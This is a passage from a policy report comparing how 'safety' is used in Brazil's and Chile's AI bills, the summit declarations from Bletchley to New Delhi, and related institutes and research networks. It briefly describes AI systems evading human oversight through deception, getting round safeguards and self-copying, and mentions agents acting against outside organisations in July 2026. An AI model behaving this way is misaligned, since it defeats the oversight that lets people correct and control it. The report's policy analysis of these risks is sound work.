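The choice matters most in the last row. Article 19 would require companies to have internal processes that can ensure the "segurança" of their AI systems. A company that read only the English translation might think it could comply by keeping hackers out. A Brazilian judge could read "segurança" as also covering harm that a system does to people, which would make the duty broader in the original than in translation. That broader reading would be an advantage for someone worried about frontier AI.

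Absorption also happens in the English texts of the African Union and UNESCO, whose drafters had both words available, so having one word for safety and security does not cause it. The single word may make frontier safety slower to explain in Brasília or Santiago, but the surrounding text of the law matters more.

### A bill waiting for its rapporteur

Brazil's Senate approved an amended version of the bill on 10 December 2024, in what Congresso em Foco describes as a symbolic vote, without a formal count. The Senate's official record shows that it sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025.

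The bill has been in the Chamber ever since. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy who has to draft the special committee's opinion, first planned to deliver a text at the end of 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, later gave 9 June 2026 as the date for the vote, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that he postponed the vote that day until he had an agreement with the Senate.

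The latest account of the bill's status is The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), which the newspaper's automated newsroom produced from the Chamber's record. On 5 November 2026 the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion. The bill had no date for a vote, and deputies had attached about 40 related bills to it. Any change by the Chamber would send the text back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, or around the start of 2029 if Brazil published it at the start of 2027.

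### Safety as a fundamental right

The stated aims in the first article of Pacheco's bill were to protect fundamental rights and ensure "seguros e confiáveis" (safe and trustworthy) systems for the benefit of people, democracy, and scientific and technological development. By July 2024 the senators had added the promotion of "responsible innovation" to the same sentence, according to a presentation by CGI.br (2024), the committee of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups that steers Brazil's internet policy.

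The 2023 bill defines eight terms, including direct and indirect discrimination, but does not define "seguro". A judge would therefore have a precise idea of unlawful bias but would have to work out the meaning of safety from context.

The bans in the Senate's version provide some of that context. Two of them cover systems that influence people's behaviour in ways that harm "health, safety or other fundamental rights", as CGI.br quotes the text in a technical note of March 2026. The word "other" makes safety a fundamental right, much as the OECD's revised principle on accountability does.

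Treating safety as a right usually works better for harms that already have a victim, because the victim can sue. Brazilian law partly avoids this problem. The 2023 bill would let people defend their rights in court individually or collectively, and refers to existing procedures for "diffuse" interests, which belong to the public at large. A public-interest group might therefore be able to sue over a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. The group would still have to persuade a court that the danger was real, probably using test results that only the developer has.

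### What the Senate would ban

The senators sorted uses of AI by risk. They would ban those of "excessive" risk and attach extra duties to "high-risk" ones. According to CGI.br, the developer of any other system would mainly have to tell people about their interaction with it, protect their data and avoid discrimination.

The banned uses include manipulating people into harmful behaviour, predicting crimes from personality traits, social scoring by public bodies and producing images of child sexual abuse. *Artificial Intelligence* (Campos Thomaz, 2025) also lists autonomous weapons. The high-risk uses include self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and recruitment. The hypothetical pension chatbot would be high-risk if it helped decide who was eligible for a pension. The frontier model underneath it would not be on the list, because the list covers only uses.

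A company's duties under the bill depend on how risky its system is. The 2023 version required every provider to assess this before putting a system on the market, but the senators changed the general rule to say that a company "may" do so. CGI.br calls this a contradiction, since a law based on risk makes little sense if assessing the risk is optional. It wants "may" changed to "must", with a simplified procedure for small companies. Even the stricter 2023 rule would have done little about frontier risk, because it required providers of general-purpose systems to assess the purposes they intended, which would not include helping someone make a pathogen.

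A less conspicuous paragraph on the banned uses comes much closer to frontier safety. It requires developers to take measures to curb the use of their systems for any of four banned purposes: manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, predicting crime and producing images of child abuse. Frontier companies are supposed to deal with biological weapons in the same way, by preventing misuse by their customers.

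The four purposes do not include weapons. The first ban, on manipulation, might cover a chatbot that talked a lonely user into an attack, but not one that helped a user who already wanted to make a weapon, because that user needs no inducement. The drafters could close this gap by adding help with biological and chemical weapons as a fifth purpose.

CGI.br has proposed the same kind of change for a different harm. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was accused of producing non-consensual sexual images on a large scale. xAI had not designed it for that purpose, so the ban on systems "with the purpose of" producing such material might not apply. CGI.br therefore wants a new ban covering sexual images of anyone who has not consented. It also wants to let regulators ban a whole system if its developer has repeatedly failed to curb forbidden uses.

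The reasoning applies to frontier models with little change. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer usually wants to prevent its most dangerous uses. If the Chamber adopted CGI.br's amendment and also added weapons to the list, which CGI.br did not suggest, a regulator could remove a model from the Brazilian market because its safeguards kept failing.

### A data protection authority in charge

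The Senate's version would create a national system for AI regulation, in which sector regulators keep authority over their own fields and the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, coordinates. CGI.br supports this choice. A separate government bill, 6.237/2025, would also make the ANPD the "residual" regulator, with full powers to make rules, supervise and punish wherever no sector regulator is responsible. The government proposed this bill to fix a possible procedural defect in the Senate's.

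The residual role matters for frontier AI because a general-purpose model belongs to no particular sector, so it would probably fall to the ANPD. The government's wording, as quoted by CGI.br, covers the development, distribution and use of AI "models and applications". Brazil would therefore have an obvious regulator for general-purpose models, unlike India.

Suppose the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, receives three reports. A woman complains that a police camera mistook her for a fugitive, a bank customer complains about an unexplained credit score, and a biologist reports that a new model gives detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The ANPD's lawyers could start on the first two at once, because both involve personal data and they know what records to request. The third would be outside their usual work, because the instructions contain nobody's personal data.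 The AI law might give them the power to act on it, but they would need to hire a biologist to judge whether the report was right.

The ANPD's early view of the bill suggests how it would regulate AI. Its position paper (ANPD, 2023) examined the bill mostly through its connections with the data protection law, including a section on high-risk AI and the processing of personal data. The paper also described the ANPD as the key authority for regulating AI, which is natural for an agency that wants the responsibility. A study by FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, similarly treats the bill's principles, including the one on systemic risks, as data protection principles, so a company that follows it will probably make its privacy officer responsible for complying with the whole law.

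A data protection authority might be better placed to learn of some loss-of-control incidents. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers is quite likely to expose personal data, and the organisation it attacks may have to report the breach. The ANPD could then be among the first public bodies in Brazil to learn that an agent had acted outside its instructions. It would normally ask whose data leaked and whether the organisation had told the people affected, and it would need to start asking why the agent did it.

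Ribeiro's plans for the Chamber's text would give regulators even more influence. Folha de Pernambuco reports that he intends to remove the risk classes and let regulators decide what counts as high risk, because a new technology may be risky today and well controlled tomorrow. A system can also become riskier, as the pension chatbot did once it could approve payments. A regulator could respond to either change faster than a legislature, but what it noticed would depend on its expertise, which for general-purpose models would be mainly in privacy.

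According to The Rio Times, it is not settled whether the bill applies to developers in the United States. If it does, the ANPD could fine a company that sells in Brazil, demand documents from it or order it to withdraw a product. These powers would matter to such a company because Brazil is a large market. They would be weak against a developer with no business there, and they would not stop people from using a model whose weights were already public.

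Withdrawing a product also protects Brazilians from some harms better than others. If the ANPD blocked a chatbot that made abusive images, Brazilians would find it harder to use the chatbot against one another. But if it blocked a model that helped with biological weapons, someone in another country could still use the model to start an epidemic that reached Brazil. To prevent that, the ANPD would have to influence the developer's safeguards everywhere, ideally before release, and for an unreleased model it would probably depend on the developer's cooperation.

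### Who argued for what in Brazil

Human-rights groups have mostly argued about discrimination and surveillance. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, warned in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that AI could perpetuate structural discrimination and racist and colonial perspectives, and presented regulation as the way to "responsible use". The coalition, which has more than 50 members, regarded the Senate-approved text as a minimum, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). It then addressed a series of briefings to the Chamber's special committee, including one on the list of risks, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025).

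The surveillance they object to is already widespread. CGI.br cites a December 2025 count of 495 active police facial recognition projects, which could be watching about 87 million people. In Buenos Aires, the authorities used a system meant for finding about 40,000 fugitives to obtain personal information on about 10 million people. CGI.br wants to delete all the bill's exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification in public and make credit scoring a high-risk use again, as it was in 2023.

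In January 2026 the consumer institute Idec asked the government to suspend Grok. In June a Chamber committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers that provides for human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). This short law would cover three of the four parts of the product-and-rights meaning.

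Industry mainly wanted fewer obligations. In 2024 Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. After an attempt to vote on the bill in a Senate committee failed, the newspaper blamed lobbying by technology companies and the confederation, as well as resistance from the right and far right. FIEMG took a milder position, asking for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising "segurança" or fundamental rights.

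Frontier-safety groups are hard to find in this record. In its note, CGI.br makes detailed proposals on sexual deepfakes, biometrics, crime prediction, social scoring and credit, but none on mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. It praises the bill for mitigating the known risks of AI systems, and all its examples have identifiable victims. These priorities are easy to defend, but they leave the bill's duties on general-purpose models without an obvious advocate. The negotiation has already lasted years, and industry could probably get those duties weakened with little opposition.

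### Chile's bill, with a replacement on the way

Chile's bill is also in its second chamber. On 26 October 2026 the Senate's Committee on Future Challenges approved it "in general", meaning the senators accepted the idea of a law without settling the articles. The opinion piece *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) gives 4 December as the proposed deadline for amendments, subject to ratification by the full Senate.

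The text comes from the government of Gabriel Boric, and his successor, José Antonio Kast, wants to replace it. In August the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called it "incongruous" and objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She looked instead to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment. Her ministry missed its September deadline for a new proposal, so the committee voted on the old text. That text's safety principle and any duty to report incidents are therefore provisional.

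The minister's two models, California's law and the Singapore Consensus, both cover loss of control. A Chilean bill based on them could in principle deal with frontier AI more directly than a European-style list of uses would. Nothing in T13's account suggests that she has this in mind.

*Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (CNN Chile, 2026) reports that the Chilean bill's current text includes four levels of risk, a set of prohibited uses, a supervisory body and fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about 1.4 billion pesos. The maximum fine would hurt a Chilean recruitment firm far more than a company that trains frontier models. CNN Chile also reports that the law would apply to foreign companies only if they were domiciled in Chile. If the final text keeps that limit, a frontier developer could avoid the law by not opening an office there.

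A separate Chilean bill on deepfakes offers a solution to this problem. It would require social media platforms to appoint a legal representative domiciled in Chile, and would let the country's future data protection agency impose fines, according to Diario Financiero's *Proyecto de ley para proteger la identidad digital de las personas*. The lower house approved it in general by 128 votes to two, which shows wide agreement on making foreign companies answerable for fake videos. Legislators could also require frontier developers to appoint a local representative.

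The debate over the AI bill has focused more on how much to regulate than on which dangers to include. Gandolfi names discrimination, misuse of personal data, lack of transparency, and automated decisions that are hard to explain or contest. He wants lighter rules for an office tool or a university research project than for a system that decides who receives essential benefits. That distinction is sensible for products, but all three could be running the same frontier model.

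### Whether "systemic risk" carries more

The 2023 Brazilian bill includes a principle of preventing and mitigating "systemic risks" from intentional uses, unintentional uses and "unforeseen effects". Intentional uses could include preparing a biological attack, and unforeseen effects could include a system that works around the people trying to correct it. The principle could therefore cover both halves of frontier safety, misuse and loss of control, but it does not by itself require anyone to run a test.

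The senators went further. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that their version sets specific obligations for general-purpose AI based on systemic risk. They defined systemic risk as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative systems "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Stones Law translates their definition of general-purpose AI as a system based on a model trained on large databases and capable of many different tasks, which would plainly include frontier models.

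Someone can call the pension chatbot "safe" or "trustworthy" after checking only the chatbot. A duty attached to the legal category of general-purpose AI also reaches the developer of the underlying model and covers the model's wider effects, whatever the purpose of the product that uses it.

The category does not clearly define the danger. An epidemic caused with a model's help would have a very significant impact on fundamental rights, and so would a chatbot that repeated racist stereotypes to millions of people. A regulator with few staff would probably start with the chatbot, because the evidence would be easy to see. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly addresses loss of control, and Brazil's regulator could borrow from it when writing detailed rules.

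"Systemic" also varies in meaning. India's committee uses it for disruptions to the supply of AI. CGI.br writes of the "systemic effects" of Grok's sexual images. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a competition bill for companies of "systemic relevance", meaning large digital platforms (Jornal do Brasil, *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital*, 2026).

The competition bill at least sets measurable limits. The competition authority can designate a company only if it meets six criteria, including revenue of at least 50 billion reais worldwide and 5 billion in Brazil. A frontier category would need a comparable measure, such as the computing power used in training or a model's results in tests of dangerous abilities. Without one, the regulator would have to assess how dangerous a model was before it could require tests that would help with that assessment.

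## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023, Brazil and Chile signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. That danger has hardly featured in the debates over their own AI bills. The Bletchley Park meeting was the first of four international AI summits, followed by Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). According to TIME, the summits were initially meant to help governments coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI. The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi does not contain the word "risk".

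### Bletchley Park

The British hosts of the AI Safety Summit used "safety" to mean mainly frontier safety. But the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses broader language. In its first paragraph, 28 countries and the European Union affirm that AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They later resolve to ensure "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe". The two vocabularies were already mixed at a British event about frontier risk, where only five of the 28 countries were African or Latin American, so the mixture did not begin in the Global South.

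The signatories use "safety" in two more ways. In the third paragraph, safety is one item in a long list that includes fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. In the fourth, they write that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, from deliberate misuse and from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology and warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

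The Bletchley Declaration mixes two meanings of AI safety, but the product-and-rights meaning does not absorb frontier risk, which has its own name and paragraph. However, people tend to quote only the first paragraph of a declaration, and an official who does so here can cite a British-led text in support of the product-and-rights meaning.

Later readers have also overstated the declaration. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), a critical essay on the summits, describes an agreement at Bletchley that governments should presume models dangerous until they are proven safe. The declaration gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and lets countries classify risks according to "national circumstances", but it contains no presumption of danger.

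### Seoul

Governments produced two main texts in Seoul, both of which appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries, none of them African or Latin American, and the European Union signed the first. They called for the "safe, secure, and trustworthy design, development, deployment, and use" of AI. They noted that organisations working on frontier AI have a particular responsibility, but did not mention weapons, catastrophe or loss of control. In an annex they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which makes it a means to innovation.

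The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a much more specific statement. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia and the Philippines were among them. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that severe risks could come from systems able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without explicit human approval.

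These are the two halves of frontier safety, with examples. India's government endorsed them 18 months before its own Guidelines. The Guidelines don't mention help with such weapons, and their list of risks includes loss of control without giving an example. A lack of available wording can't explain these omissions. Perhaps the officials who negotiate abroad and the committee that drafted the Guidelines didn't consult each other.

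The ministers also mixed their vocabulary. Their principles for "AI safety and security" include privacy, explainability, accountability and data protection, and they promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". But the third paragraph on safety does mention weapons.

The ministers promised only limited action on this. They accepted an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of severe-risk models "developed in our jurisdictions", which requires little of a country where nobody develops frontier models. Another promise, on frameworks for managing frontier models, is more useful to Kenya or Chile because it covers models that people use there. The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

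Bot Populi's essay says that by the Seoul summit the safety debate "had shrunk" to malicious uses such as weapons. This overlooks the passage on evading oversight and the ministers' principles on privacy and data protection. Still, the essay's complaint that the state's duty of care then dropped out of the summits is close to Segun and colleagues' worry about a narrowly technical debate.

### Paris

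France and India co-chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit. In their statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the participants want AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also list "safety" among the questions for global reflection, alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

The statement does not name frontier AI or catastrophic harm. The only specific danger in its paragraph on "Trust and Safety" is to the integrity of information. That fits how internet companies use the phrase, for the teams that deal with abusive content, but it is far from risks such as biological weapons. The participants praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, so the statement is connected to frontier risk only through those references. It does not include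 the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris.

Paris is the clearest case of absorption in the series, since the summit's statement uses "safe" and "safety" repeatedly but has no separate name for the frontier meaning. The African Union Commission signed the statement, which acknowledges the Union's continental strategy and UNESCO's recommendation, among other initiatives. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) covers only civil uses of AI, as does the UN resolution of 2024.

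The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported from Paris that Washington gave no immediate reason and that a British spokesperson cited the national interest. eNCA (2026) later summarised the American objection as being that regulation could hold back innovation. Dropping frontier risk from the text had evidently not made it acceptable to the United States, which develops many of the frontier models.

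### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers had told the UK Parliament in 2023 that the institute would build public capacity for safety testing and research. The renamed institute kept working on frontier models. The government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

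Britain therefore dropped part of the product-and-rights meaning and kept the frontier one, but called it "security", a word that specialists usually reserve for resistance to attack. The word fits deliberate misuse well but loss of control less well, as the institute's evaluation of July 2026 showed.

The American change followed in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the centre's new instructions were largely about security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. The centre therefore kept much of the work on misuse, but loss of control was not among his examples. Requiring risks to be demonstrable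 could also cause the same difficulty as India's preference for "empirical evidence of harm", depending on whether a worrying test result counts as a demonstration.

### New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", while the corresponding pillar of India's own AI programme is called "safe and trusted AI". In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), the endorsing governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust and maximising benefits. The declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

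The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already has the same section almost word for word, so the change was not a last-minute edit. The word "safe" had also been acceptable in Indian diplomacy. When ministers of the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi in July 2024, their declaration used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and acknowledged risks from advanced systems in particular (GPAI, 2024).

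It is unclear who wanted the new wording, but a plausible guess is that the hosts chose it with Washington in mind. The American government had just removed "safety" from the name of its institute. This time it signed, although eNCA quotes the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI". India also delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. This doesn't prove that the word was part of a bargain, and an earlier draft might support a different explanation.

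The language had changed considerably by the New Delhi summit. At Bletchley, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding" of frontier risks, and of what to do about them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised remedies including technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks, "industry-led voluntary measures" and the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks.

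Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a summit series that moved from safety to the spread of AI, but argues that safety "still played a part" in New Delhi. It quotes the declaration's passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which leaves out the word "safe". Readers who know the earlier summits will take the phrase to include safety, but a ministry that starts with this declaration has no reason to.

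The word "frontier" still appeared in a separate set of voluntary company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. At Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy models whose risks exceeded certain thresholds. The two New Delhi commitments were to share data on how people use AI and to develop ways to measure performance in many languages, according to Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, whose remarks appear in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Both are worthwhile, but "frontier" here describes the companies and has little to do with the danger.

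### Who signed

The table lists signatories from the three regions. Its New Delhi signatories include Costa Rica and Guatemala, which joined after the summit and helped bring the total to 91 countries and organisations (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Armenia and Cyprus, which some lists count as Asian, signed in Paris and New Delhi.

| Text | Frontier or catastrophic risk | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | Asia |
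|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Both named | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil, Chile | China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, UAE |
| Seoul, leaders | Frontier AI named, without specific dangers | None | None | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Seoul, ministers | Severe frontier risks named, including weapons and evasion of oversight | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Chile, Mexico | India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, UAE |
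| Paris | Neither named | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, African Union Commission | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, UAE |
| New Delhi | Neither named | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, UAE, Uzbekistan |

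At Seoul, the leaders of rich countries signed the vaguer of the two texts, while African, Latin American and Asian ministers helped to agree the series' most explicit text on frontier risk. This is evidence against the view that frontier risk disappeared from the summit texts because more countries from the Global South joined. The number of countries may matter more than their region, because 90 governments may not agree on wording that 27 can accept. The hosts' aims also matter. France wanted action and investment, and India wanted wider access to AI.

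Kenya, Rwanda, Chile, India and Indonesia signed at all four summits. Their governments therefore endorsed a description of AI-assisted weapons and of systems that evade oversight, and then two declarations that describe neither. Nigeria, which had signed at the first three summits, and South Africa were not on the New Delhi list.

### A network with two names

On 20 February 2026, the organisers of a session at the New Delhi summit launched a research network for the Global South. The programme called it the "Global South AI Safety Research Network", but on stage Singh and Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, used its official name, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Futures Lab's *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report* (2026) also uses the official name, while the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026)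 has "on" instead of "for".

The founders do not appear to have explained the choice publicly. Singh complained in his speech that when people talk about trusted or safe AI, some listeners think they want to stifle innovation. The founders may have chosen "trustworthy" to sound less like they were calling for restrictions, but Singh's complaint covered both words, so this is only a guess. They have not avoided "safety" either. Three months after the launch, they announced that the network's main publication would be a Global South AI Safety Report.

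The network has five founding members:

- Digital Futures Lab
- the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, under Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that wrote India's Guidelines
- the Global Center on AI Governance, which co-leads the African safety hub in Cape Town
- ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute
- International Innovation Corps

Several people who have shaped African and Indian policy on AI safety are also shaping the network, which should help it reach governments.

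Aneja announced five projects for the first year. The members would build benchmarks for AI in many languages and create a taxonomy of gender-related harms to improve incident reporting. They would also write guidance for governments that buy AI, test whether AI tools for health information meet doctors' needs, and develop better evaluation methods, beginning with effects on the labour market.

An example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation shows why this work belongs under "safety". When a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken, the expression in her language translates literally as "I have thrown away water". She needs to get to a clinic, but an advice service that relies on the literal translation could miss the emergency, and she or her baby could die. This is a reliability failure that an English-language test would not reveal.

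None of the five projects is about mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. Speakers at the launch raised frontier risk but soon moved on to other subjects. Singh mentioned the risks of frontier models and the international survey led by Yoshua Bengio, and said that identifying risks was not enough without tools to measure them. His example of a missing tool was a benchmark for India's 22 official languages. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, wanted the network to work with frontier companies so that their models would be "safe beyond secure". He then counted environmental damage, bias and disinformation as safety issues.

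Thigo's practical proposals leave more room for frontier work than the five projects do. He suggested an annual red-teaming exercise and pointed out that researchers in poorer countries lack computing power and must evaluate models from the outside. He also proposed a Global South AI Safety Report with "an expansive definition of what safety is", and the network has taken up that idea. Digital Futures Lab hopes to publish the first edition before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. The report is meant to classify "context-specific AI safety harms" and assess where existing safety frameworks fall short. A chapter on dangerous capabilities would fit that plan, but the announcement does not mention one.

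Neither the network nor the British institute has "safety" in its name, but they work on different problems. The network works on gender harms and on languages that large developers neglect, while the British institute has moved away from bias and tests whether models can help people with weapons. A Kenyan health ministry about to buy an AI assistant would have reason to consult both. It could probably get the network's benchmarks directly, but its access to the pathogen tests would depend on what the British government and the developer were willing to share.

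## Does the vocabulary make frontier risk hard to state?

Suppose an adviser is helping to draft a national AI strategy. She wants to add one sentence, asking the government to find out whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. If absorption does the damage that its critics fear, she will run into four problems:

1. The name is taken. The draft already has a section on "safety", about data breaches and biased software, and her colleagues assume that it covers her concern.
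2. The government acts on evidence of past harm, and she has no victim to point to.
3. The job of keeping AI safe goes to a data protection or consumer authority, which employs nobody who could judge her claim.
4. Tests and international scores measure the harms that those authorities handle, so the country can do well without her sentence.

The argument that this vocabulary makes frontier risk hard to state is itself hard to test, because it is about causes. A national strategy that doesn't mention biological weapons is consistent with the argument, but the government might also have left them out because it had no money to address the problem, or because it had considered the problem and preferred to work on something else.

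### A name that is already taken

The African Union's definition of "safe and secure" AI is about keeping out intruders, which shows how a text can look complete without the frontier meaning. The more specific phrase "loss of control" can also lose that meaning. Segun and colleagues count existential risk as part of AI safety, but under a heading that includes "loss of control" they discuss drones that harm civilians by accident, extremists who might hijack military AI, private military contractors who use AI without oversight, and terrorists who use it for propaganda. Most of these are cases of the wrong people having control, and none involves a system that resists correction.

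However, some Global South governments are able to state frontier risk. India's committee listed "loss of control" by name. African, Latin American and Indian ministers had already endorsed the Seoul text on weapons and AI evading oversight, and several of their governments have nominees on the panel that advises Bengio and colleagues on the International AI Safety Report.

There is also no clear case of an official turning down a frontier proposal because "safety" already covered it. Such a refusal might happen in a meeting and leave no record, but one documented example would make the argument much stronger. "Hard to state" is therefore too strong. The cases support the weaker claim that frontier risk is easy to leave out, because a draft with a safety section looks complete.

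Publications from outside the Global South also put safety under a broader heading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats safety as one dimension of "responsible AI", in a layer with security and robustness. A document can still cover safety separately under a broad heading. The "Safe and Trusted AI" chapter of the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* (2026) has separate sections on trustworthy AI, AI safety, and the risks of general-purpose AI.

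"Taken" also suggests that the word once belonged to frontier researchers, which is doubtful. Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli describe the changing use of "safety" in AI as concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words about harm gradually expand to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. Engineers were using "safety" long before either camp in AI policy, mostly to mean that a machine would not kill or injure anyone. Its use in AI policy has since widened to include unfair loan decisions and leaked records, which injure nobody physically, and frontier researchers have extended it to catastrophes that have never happened.

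Frontier safety is closer to the older meaning of safety in its aim, which is to prevent deaths, while reliability testing is closer in method, because engineers can check a known machine for known faults. Neither camp can therefore settle the dispute by claiming the original meaning. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, find that the subject has become more contested as it has become more prominent, partly because of competing definitions. A word that covers everything from a wrong answer about a pension to human extinction gives officials little guidance on what to do.

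### Harm that has already happened

India's preference for "empirical evidence of harm" is the clearest case of a rule that would stop the adviser. She can show the committee only test results and expert opinion, not something like a rejected job applicant's letter. The vocabulary may have helped produce the rule, because if "safety" means protecting consumers and citizens, their complaints are the natural evidence.

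But a similar rule exists without this vocabulary in the United States, where the institute that no longer has "safety" in its name still has to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". India's rule also leaves room for threats to life. The demand for evidence is a separate obstacle, which governments can combine with either meaning of safety.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of what African governments say about AI, offers an explanation that does not depend on vocabulary. Disinformation, bias and privacy violations fit familiar rules, have identifiable victims and create political pressure. Politicians are often among the victims, and those who have been targeted by deepfakes can want a law against them without having a definition of AI safety.

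The events of July 2026 have made the rule easier to satisfy for loss of control. In the British evaluation and the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents acted against outside organisations, so regulators now have real incidents with dates and logs. For biological weapons, the adviser still has to argue from tests.

### Who gets the job

Brazil fits the argument best. If its AI bill passes in its current form, a data protection authority will coordinate the regulatory system and probably handle general-purpose models, even though its staff have expertise in personal data but not in pathogens.

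It is less clear that the word "seguro" influenced this choice. Legislators had an existing agency with lawyers, legal powers and a strong interest in the work, and they would probably have chosen it whatever adjective was in the first article. The influence may even run the other way, since the agency has mostly read the bill as a matter of data protection.

The other cases are mixed. The African Union's advisory group on AI came out of a request from its Peace and Security Council, not from a data protection body. Staff and money matter more than an institute's name. India's AI Safety Institute has no director, while Britain's institute kept testing frontier models after it dropped "safety" from its name.

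### What the Global Index counts

The argument is stronger when applied to scores. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), produced for the Global Center on AI Governance, compares 138 countries in 19 areas. According to ICTworks, these areas fall under three dimensions: human rights, governance, and the capacity for responsible AI. IDRC, one of the funders, describes responsible AI as AI that respects and protects all human rights, from design to governance. The Index therefore starts from the rights half of the product-and-rights meaning.

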